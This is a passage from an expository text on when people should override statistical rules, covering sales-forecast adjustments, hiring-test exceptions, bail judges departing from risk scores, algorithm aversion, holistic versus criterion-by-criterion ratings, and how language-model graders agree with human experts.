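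At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Large changes usually helped, while small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm. Lowering a forecast helped much more than raising it. More than a third of the increases went in the wrong direction, as when someone raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and sales turn out to be 580. If the three companies had accepted only the decreases, the error would have fallen by over 20 percentage points.

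Fildes and Goodwin suggest that a large change takes courage because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so people make one only when they have solid information about the future. Many small changes seem to be a way of looking busy. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change a larger share of the forecasts they discuss early than of those they discuss later, when everyone is tired. The two researchers blame the bad increases on optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

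Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, also found that increases went in the wrong direction more often than cuts, and they built statistical models to remove such biases. A company could similarly use the formula above to keep a smaller share of increases than of cuts.

The measure used for the companies' errors exaggerates the contrast. A forecast of 100 for a product that sells 50 is 100 per cent off, while a forecast of 50 for a product that sells 100 is 50 per cent off. Mistaken increases therefore count for more than mistaken cuts. This probably inflates the 20 points, but it can't explain why increases went in the wrong direction so often.

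Some of the forecasters' success may also be due to weak formulas. The forecasters sometimes fitted the software's methods to only the last six months of sales, and a formula with more data might have made some of the same improvements. The same may be true of the economic forecasters in the Boston Fed's 1990 article, whose adjustments usually helped, because a better model needs less adjustment.

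### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruit for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Among workers with a recorded departure, half had left within 99 days, although firms pay for several weeks of training. The firms introduced an online test at different times in different places. A formula rated 48 per cent of applicants green, 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red. Managers saw the colour but could hire whomever they liked, so the rule served as advice.

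The advice helped. After allowing for location, date and other differences, people hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer than people hired without it.

Hoffman and colleagues then examined whether managers who more often overruled the test made better hires. They counted one exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the one with the worse colour and passed over the other, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for two jobs, and the manager hires a green and a yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of four greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring both reds ahead of the other eight applicants would have made the maximum of 16, so the manager's exception rate is 25 per cent. The average across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants was 22 per cent.

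Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6 per cent less time in the job. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more should have hired better people. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about 26 per cent at a location with an average exception rate, but by only 9 per cent at one a standard deviation above average and by 45 per cent at one a standard deviation below.

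Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster, though they had figures on output per hour for only about a quarter of the workers. A more serious problem is that their data did not show job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow because every green had turned the job down looks the same as one who overruled the test. The result held when they used only groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where managers should run out of greens less often.

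Few managers came close to making no exceptions, so the study doesn't establish that the firms should have banned them. The managers also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, since they generally did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues think that managers' private information may be more useful in skilled jobs.

### The applicants nobody hired

A firm has to compare the person it hired with the person it passed over to find out whether an exception was right, and it usually never sees the second person work. Hoffman and colleagues could make a rough comparison because managers hired some of the passed-over applicants in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over for a yellow stayed in the job about 4 per cent longer than the yellow, though this estimate is imprecise. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14 per cent longer than the red, and yellows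 passed over for a red stayed 12 per cent longer. But these applicants are also a selected group, because a manager eventually chose them, and those who were never hired may have been worse.

The records of accepted people can mislead, as an invented example shows. A rule picks 100 candidates. The manager accepts 80 of them and replaces the other 20 with personal choices. Of the 80, 60 do well (75 per cent), and of the 20 replacements, 14 do well (70 per cent), so the overrides look slightly harmful. But the manager may have rejected the rule's weakest picks. If only 10 of those 20 would have done well, the overrides gained four good employees. If 17 would have done well, the overrides lost three, and the firm's records would be the same either way.

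Missing outcomes can also make a good rule look useless. A manager who hires low scorers only when they are outstanding in some other way will get unusually good low scorers, so the scores will seem to predict little among the people hired.

### Bail judges who depart from a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around the missing outcomes in a study of bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Bail judges there decide whether defendants await trial in jail. By law they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. The judges see two risk scores, which add up points for facts such as age and past convictions. The highest score for the risk of a new arrest produces a recommendation to detain. Across 37,855 cases, the 62 judges overrode 12 per cent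 of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain.

Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But which judge hears a case depends largely on who is on shift, so all the judges see a similar mix of defendants. Angelova and colleagues took everyone below a given risk score and plotted each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against the share that the judge released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate if the city released everybody below that score, as a rule with that cutoff would. They repeated this for many cutoffs so that they could compare each judge with a rule that released the same share of defendants, and a judge wouldn't look worse than the rule merely for being lenient.

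The result depended on this step. Assuming instead that all the detained defendants would have misbehaved, or that none would have, meant that the share of judges who did worse than the rule could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher with the judges' overrides than under the rule alone. An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the rule, with a standard error of 6 points, so the share who beat it could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points.

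Judges who did better relative to the rule in the first half of their cases also tended to do so in the second half (a correlation of .64 after allowing for noise), so the differences between judges were not just luck. But judges averaged about 600 cases each, which was generally too few to identify the good ones reliably, so the city could not simply have let only the best judges override the rule.

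Angelova and colleagues also examined how the better judges differed from the rest. Their "high-skill" group includes every judge with less than a 90 per cent probability of being worse than the rule, so it probably contains some who were worse. The high-skill judges overrode the rule about as often as their colleagues. In a survey, they reported giving more weight than the others to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race. The low-skill judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only clear link among eight characteristics. If the eight tests were independent, at least one such link would appear by chance about a third of the time.

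Judges also have reasons for following advice that are unrelated to accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, perhaps because judges could expect less blame if the defendant reoffended. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour soon returned to normal, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

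### Experiments that combine people and algorithms

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments that tested people alone, an algorithm alone and the two together on the same task. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better than either when the people were more accurate than the algorithm, but worse than the algorithm when the algorithm was more accurate, as it is for an employer whose rule already predicts better than its managers.

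Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It covers 420 papers, which AI agents found and coded, and shares almost no studies with the earlier work. People did better with AI than without it, by .53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did .35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The pattern is therefore the same with the newer systems. The update excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it is only indirect evidence about sums of attribute scores.

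Both reviews slightly underrate combinations because they identify the better performer from the results, and the higher scorer has usually had some luck. If people and AI were equally good and each average came from 50 independent results, luck alone would put the higher average about .08 standard deviations above its true level, which is too little to explain the whole gap.

In the 2026 data, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits Dawes's advice that experts should supply the scores and let a formula add them.

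### Why people resist rules

Highhouse (2008), in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, argues that two beliefs lead employers to resist formulas. They think job performance can be predicted almost perfectly, so a formula that leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained looks like a failure. They also think that experience makes people good at judging candidates. An interviewer's errors are easier to overlook than a formula's because only the formula's expected error is known in advance.

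Knowing the research doesn't remove these beliefs. In a survey of 206 personnel professionals that Highhouse describes, respondents agreed by more than three to one that tests were an effective way to evaluate candidates. But by a similar margin, they also thought they could learn more from an informal chat.

People sometimes trust formulas at first. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that lay people often rely more on advice from an algorithm than from a person. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm's advice less, which made them less accurate. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) describe their earlier experiments, in which most participants chose an algorithm when they knew nothing about its record. After seeing it make mistakes, they were much more likely to choose a human forecaster, even if they had also seen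 the algorithm outperform the human. The researchers call this *algorithm aversion*.

Neumann and colleagues add autonomy and status as motives, which have little to do with accuracy. Professionals who combine scores in their heads have more of both than those who apply a formula.

### What a little control achieves

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would accept an imperfect formula if they could alter its answers. Participants used nine facts about each of 20 high-school students to predict how the students had ranked in a maths test, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could rely on their own forecasts or on a statistical model that used the same facts. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some participants had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while others could make limited changes.

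| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, 288 people in a laboratory | Chose the model, 816 people online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

People wanted some control but hardly cared how much. Participants who could make changes predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model. Limiting changes to 2 percentiles means they do little harm, since they can't raise the average error by more than 2 percentiles. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of it and were more likely to choose it again.

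A rule improves decisions only if people use it. In Kuncel and colleagues' collection, the validity for predicting job performance is .44 for a rule and .28 for people. If 47 per cent of managers adopt the rule and the others use their own judgment, the average validity is about .36. If 70 per cent adopt a version that they can alter slightly, and their changes lower its validity to .42, the average is .38. The alterable version gives the higher average as long as its validity stays above about .39. An organisation that can make the rule compulsory, as the Israeli army did, gets the full .44 and doesn't need to allow changes.

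Allowing only small changes suits tasks like this one, where participants had no information that the model lacked. It would work badly for the food company, whose large changes were the useful ones. A sales department would do better to discourage small changes and allow large ones when someone can give a specific reason, such as a promotion that the formula doesn't account for.

Training is another way to increase acceptance, but its effects can fade. Neumann and colleagues asked 171 people to predict university applicants' first-year grades from their school grades, an admission test and a personal statement. Participants also saw the prediction of a rule that used only the school grades and the test. On average, predictions differed from the rule's by .39 grade points among participants who had watched a ten-minute video on why rules predict better, and by .52 among the rest. A month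 later the figures were .38 and .45, and the video no longer clearly affected accuracy.

Every group in the experiment predicted less accurately than the rule. The rule's validity was about .50, which corresponds to putting 67 of every 100 pairs of applicants in the right order. The group that had seen the video and earned money for accuracy reached roughly .42, or 64 pairs, and the group with neither the video nor the payment reached .35, or 61 pairs. The personal statements, which the rule ignored, did not improve the prediction of grades.

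### What to record

To learn whether its overrides help, an organisation has to save the rule's original answer, the final answer and the outcome. Many organisations overwrite the rule's answer with the final one. With all three records, an organisation can calculate b for each forecaster, and separately for increases and cuts. If people also write down their own answer before they see the rule's, the organisation can check whether an average of the two would have been more accurate.

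An organisation that allows overrides should record the reason for each one at the time, before anyone knows the outcome. In a survey of 149 forecasters by Fildes and Goodwin, 69 per cent said their companies recorded reasons, but none of the four companies they studied did so effectively. Employers should also note which candidates turned down an offer, information that Hoffman and colleagues lacked.

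The rule's answer and the changed answer can be compared fairly only if both predict the same outcome. At the retailer, upward changes seemed to raise the average error from 32 to 65 per cent, but the forecasters were estimating how much stock would keep the shop from running out, which is deliberately higher than expected sales.

A company eventually learns how much it sold, whatever it forecast, but an employer never learns how the rejected candidates would have done. Whenever a manager wants to replace the rule's choice with another candidate, the employer could compare the two methods by tossing a coin to decide which candidate to hire. The two groups of hires would then differ only because of chance and the quality of the two methods. A court can't jail people by coin toss, but it can assign cases to judges at random, as the city's shifts nearly did.

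As with acquisitions, such a test needs nearly 400 cases of each kind to detect a difference between success rates of 50 and 60 per cent. If managers propose an override for one hire in five, the firm needs about 4,000 hires. The firms in Hoffman and colleagues' study made an average of about 6,000 hires each after they introduced job testing. Small employers hire too few people to run the test themselves, so they have to rely on what larger organisations find.

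## What can be shown when there is no later outcome to check?

An employer can later see how well a new hire does the job, but a teacher who gives an essay 4 out of 5 will get no later result that shows whether the score was right. The same is true of someone choosing between a light laptop and a cheap one, since the right choice depends on what the buyer wants.

Grant proposals can be only partly checked against later outcomes. Grens's *NIH Grant Reviews Don't Predict Success* describes a study of projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Reviewers' scores did not correlate well with how often other scientists later cited the resulting publications. But a funder may care more about helping patients than about citations, and rejected proposals usually produce no research to compare.

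Without an agreed outcome, researchers measure how well judges agree with each other, or with themselves on another day. They also measure how well a verdict agrees with a reference judgment, such as an expert's. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy. If every teacher marked essays by counting words, their marks would agree perfectly but would reflect quality only as well as length does.

Low agreement is more informative. If two teachers' marks correlate .31 and their errors don't tend to run in opposite directions, at least one teacher's marks correlate no more than √.31, or about .56, with the essays' true merit.

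### One rating or five

The NIH once refused to have reviewers rate separate aspects of a proposal, saying that nobody had compared separate and overall ratings using scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes therefore made the comparison at scientific conventions (*Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, 2006). Some participants gave each talk a single overall rating, while others rated it on five criteria. Those who used the five criteria agreed with each other more in four of the six sessions, significantly so in three, and the difference across all sessions was also significant. In a second experiment, with posters, participants who gave separate ratings again agreed more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

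Adding up several scores can raise agreement simply because slips cancel out. Suppose the part of a rating that all judges share has a variance of 1. Each judge also has a lasting personal view of the talk as a whole, with a variance of t, and makes random slips, with a variance of s. Two judges' overall ratings then correlate 1/(1 + t + s). If each judge scores five criteria and makes a new slip on each, the correlation between their averages is

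1 / (1 + t + s/5)

If t is .5 and s is 1, agreement rises from .40 to .59. If t is 1.4 and s is .1, it rises only from .40 to .41. Separate scoring therefore helps a lot when judges are careless, but hardly at all when they have firm and different opinions.

Other studies also found a mix of gains and ties. In *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses*, 115 workers rated their own jobs on 13 scales on two occasions. Combining the scores by formula improved agreement among workers. However, overall judgments were as stable over time as the combined scores and agreed as well with the ratings of supervisors and job analysts.

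In *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, Cho (1992) asked people to rate six imaginary jobs twice, two weeks apart, using anything from a single overall rating to 12 specific attributes. The more attributes people scored, the closer their second total was to their first. But the correlation between the two sessions did not change significantly, so there was no clear sign that people ordered the jobs more consistently. Averaging 12 scores reduces the change between sessions, but it may also reduce the differences between jobs. A correlation based on six jobs is also imprecise, so Cho could have missed a real improvement.

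Scoring attributes separately also can't help much if people disagree about the attributes themselves. *Inter-rater agreement in the scoring of abstracts*, a study of submissions to a medical conference, reports agreement of 0 on both the importance of the topic and originality, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was .44 on whether the research had achieved its aim and .31 on the total of all seven scores. A study of public speaking, described on the Association of American Colleges and Universities' *VALUE Research Hub*, found agreement of .23 on word choice, .65 on visual aids and .63 on an overall score. Agreement would therefore have been much lower if a word choice score had replaced the overall one.

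In *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment?*, Sievers (2023) notes that education researchers have reached no consensus on which method is more reliable. This is unsurprising, given how much the results depend on the attributes.

### When a person's own judgments conflict

Someone may rate one college higher overall but give another a higher total when rating attributes separately. Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, looked for a reference judgment that could show which to believe. In two experiments, participants rated colleges overall, rated each of their four attributes separately, and compared the colleges in pairs. The researchers added up the attribute ratings, both with equal weights and with weights based on how important each participant said the attributes were.

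The sums followed the four characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did, which is almost inevitable because the sums are made up of ratings of those characteristics. The paired comparisons are a better test, though they slightly favor the overall ratings, since choosing between two colleges is itself an overall judgment. The sums still matched people's choices better than the overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60.

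This result suggests that a sum can sometimes express a person's preferences better than the person's own overall rating, although participants in all the experiments preferred to give overall ratings. The result can't show that the preferences are good.

### Weights that depend on what people want

An employer with enough data can find out whether leadership predicts performance better than tact does, but a teacher cannot use data to determine whether originality should count for more than grammar, because that depends on what the teacher values in an essay.

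People can agree about every attribute and still prefer different answers. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to compare pairs of answers to the same query. On 21 pairs that the researchers selected because AI models disagreed about them, two people agreed 92.8 per cent of the time about which answer had more of a particular attribute, but chose the same overall winner only 57.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. The gap is probably smaller for pairs that weren't selected this way.

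Different priorities don't explain every disagreement. The study also had 21 AI models judge about 50,000 pairs of answers on 87 attributes. When two models preferred different answers, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64 per cent of the time, so some of their disagreements were about facts.

Weights can also depend on how good or bad an attribute is. Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, asked 104 students in late 2020 how likely they would be to accept various imaginary COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccines differed in price, side effects and effectiveness. A weighted average with constant weights did not fit the answers. The following formula, in which p, r and e are the values of the price, risk and effectiveness on an 11-point scale, fitted much better:

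intention = .15 × 5.84 + .21p + .27r + .38e − .21 × (highest of p, r and e − lowest)

The first term is the impression people have without any information. The last term moves weight from the vaccine's best attribute to its worst. Effectiveness therefore has a weight of .17 when it is the vaccine's best attribute, .38 when it is in the middle and .59 when it is the worst.

The extra weight can change which vaccine comes first. One vaccine costs $10,000, gives a few people sore arms and leaves 10 per cent of those vaccinated to fall ill with COVID-19. Another costs $400, gives one person in ten fever and headaches for two weeks and leaves 30 per cent to fall ill. Birnbaum's estimates give these results:

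| Method | $10,000 vaccine | $400 vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of p, r and e | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Formula without the last term | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Full formula | 5.6 | 6.2 |

A plain sum recommends the vaccine that the average student would be less likely to take. Most students can't simply have been mistaken, because an excellent vaccine that costs $10,000 is no use to someone who can't afford it. The full formula is still a fixed rule, so the example is evidence against a plain sum but not against fixed rules in general.

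The students also differed in how they weighted the attributes. When Birnbaum fitted the formula to each person separately, 83 of the 104 gave extra weight to the worst attribute. Effectiveness had the largest weight for 65 students, price for 21 and risk for 18. These were stated intentions, and the real vaccines were free, so the exact weights may not apply to actual decisions.

The weight people give each attribute can also depend on the purpose of the verdict. Birnbaum describes an experiment by Champagne and Stevenson (1994) in which people used the same kind of information about employees' work to decide on rewards and punishments. They gave more weight to the parts of the job an employee did badly when deciding on rewards, and to the parts done well when deciding on punishments. A single set of weights would therefore misrepresent how people made at least one of these decisions.

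### Do shoppers want the average?

Online shops usually take the mean of customers' star ratings. These scores come from many buyers rather than several attributes, but the shop still has to choose how to weight them. *Aggregation processes in customer rating systems* (van Straaten, Mir Djawadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shoppers would combine the ratings in the same way.

In Germany, 107 students saw the star ratings of three products at a time, without the products' names, and ranked the three. They did this for 12 types of product. They had a reason to answer honestly, because each student received a USB stick based on one of their rankings, with a 70 per cent chance of getting their first choice and a 30 per cent chance of their second.

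About 44 per cent of the rankings matched the order of the means exactly, compared with 17 per cent expected from random ranking. Showing students the means and percentages made almost no difference. The mean also described the students as a group better than any other rule tested.

Individual students followed different rules, however. For 99 of them, one rule fitted best:

| Rule | Students |
|---|---|
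| Highest mean | 51 |
| Most 4- and 5-star ratings minus 1- and 2-star ratings | 17 |
| Fewest 1- and 2-star ratings | 14 |
| Fewest 1-star ratings | 12 |
| Most 5-star ratings, or most 4- and 5-star ratings | 5 |

Suppose 80 per cent of buyers give one tablet five stars and 20 per cent give it one star. Another tablet gets five stars from 10 per cent and four stars from the rest. The first has the higher mean, 4.2 against 4.1, but anyone who mainly wants to avoid a bad tablet should buy the second. Van Straaten and colleagues suggest that shops let customers choose how to combine the ratings.

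With only twelve rankings, similar rules are hard to tell apart, so some students are probably in the wrong group. But the groups are too large to dismiss, and a list sorted by the mean may put the wrong product first for a sizeable minority of shoppers.

### Automated graders and the share of yes answers

Developers also use language models to grade essays and other models' answers. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues tested whether these graders agree more closely with people when scoring separate criteria (*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, 2026). They used two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

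In one task, the graders judged how well a piece of text followed instructions. They either gave an overall rating from 1 to 5 or answered a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text met a particular requirement. The researchers compared each kind of score with the same kind of score from human experts, using Kendall's τ to measure agreement. Leaving ties aside, τ is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

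| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | .536 | .470 |
| Separate questions, asked one at a time | .464 | .445 |
| Separate questions, asked together | .167 | .166 |

For essays, separate criteria generally did no better than an overall rating. On one topic, GPT-4o's agreement was higher on four of the five criteria than on the overall rating. On the other two topics, its agreement was lower on most of the criteria, though adding examples and context to the instructions raised it on all of them.

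Huynh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the aggregation rule may explain the poor results on following instructions. The rule was the share of questions answered yes, which counts a trivial requirement as much as an essential one. This can't account for the lowest figures, though. The models answered yes far too often when they handled all the questions together, so the separate scores were poor before they were combined.

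The human experts' scores test the rule more directly, because the same people answered the yes/no questions and gave the overall ratings. The rank correlation between their share of yes answers and their overall ratings was only .534. If there were no ties, the two scores would order about 77 of every 100 pairs the same way. The disagreements could come from unequal weights, a requirement missing from the list or careless overall ratings, and nobody can tell which without an outcome.

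The researchers compared separate essay scores with overall ones without using weights. They ranked one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This requires no value judgment about the criteria, but it often can't rank a pair of essays. If scores on five criteria follow a bell curve and correlate .5 with each other, only a third of pairs can be ranked.

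Cao and colleagues kept each AI judge's attribute judgments but fitted new weights to reference verdicts. Average agreement with those verdicts on new pairs rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. They also gave four models a list of six criteria and let each reach an overall verdict. Fitted weights on the same six criteria did better than the model's own verdict for three of the models and practically tied for the fourth.

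But weights that reproduce one set of verdicts can be wrong for another. The preferred answers tended to be wordier in one of the datasets and less wordy in another. A plain sum can't fit both, because whether wordiness should raise or lower the score depends on whose preferences the sum is supposed to represent.

### What a rule still secures

If a funder announces that originality will count twice as much as feasibility, two proposals with the same scores get the same total, and applicants can see the weights and dispute them. The Swiss National Science Foundation, by contrast, has asked reviewers to rate three criteria and also give an overall assessment. In *Influence of Evaluation Criteria on Overall Assessment in Peer Review*, Würth, Milzow and Egger had to analyse thousands of ratings to estimate how much each criterion influenced the overall assessment.

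Separate scoring can also make it harder to let in considerations that shouldn't count, such as a liking for applicants from one's old university. In their third experiment, with job applicants, Arkes and colleagues tested the idea that people like overall ratings because they make it easier to let such considerations in. Separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant facts. But an assessor who favours an applicant can still raise every score.

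A score from a fixed rule also leaves out any merit that isn't on the rule's list. Sadler argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that breaking a grade into preset criteria doesn't capture the full complexity of the judgment and can distort the result. For example, an essay may deserve a high mark for a quality the teacher did not foresee. The teacher can add that quality to the list for the next class, but has to decide whether changing the rule for the current class would be fair to students who followed the published criteria.

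Applying a rule also doesn't show that its weights are right. A panel that can't agree on the weights can still see how much the disagreement matters by ranking the proposals under each member's weights. Some proposals may win under every set. For the others, the panel has to decide what kind of research it wants to fund, and scoring the proposals more carefully won't settle that.
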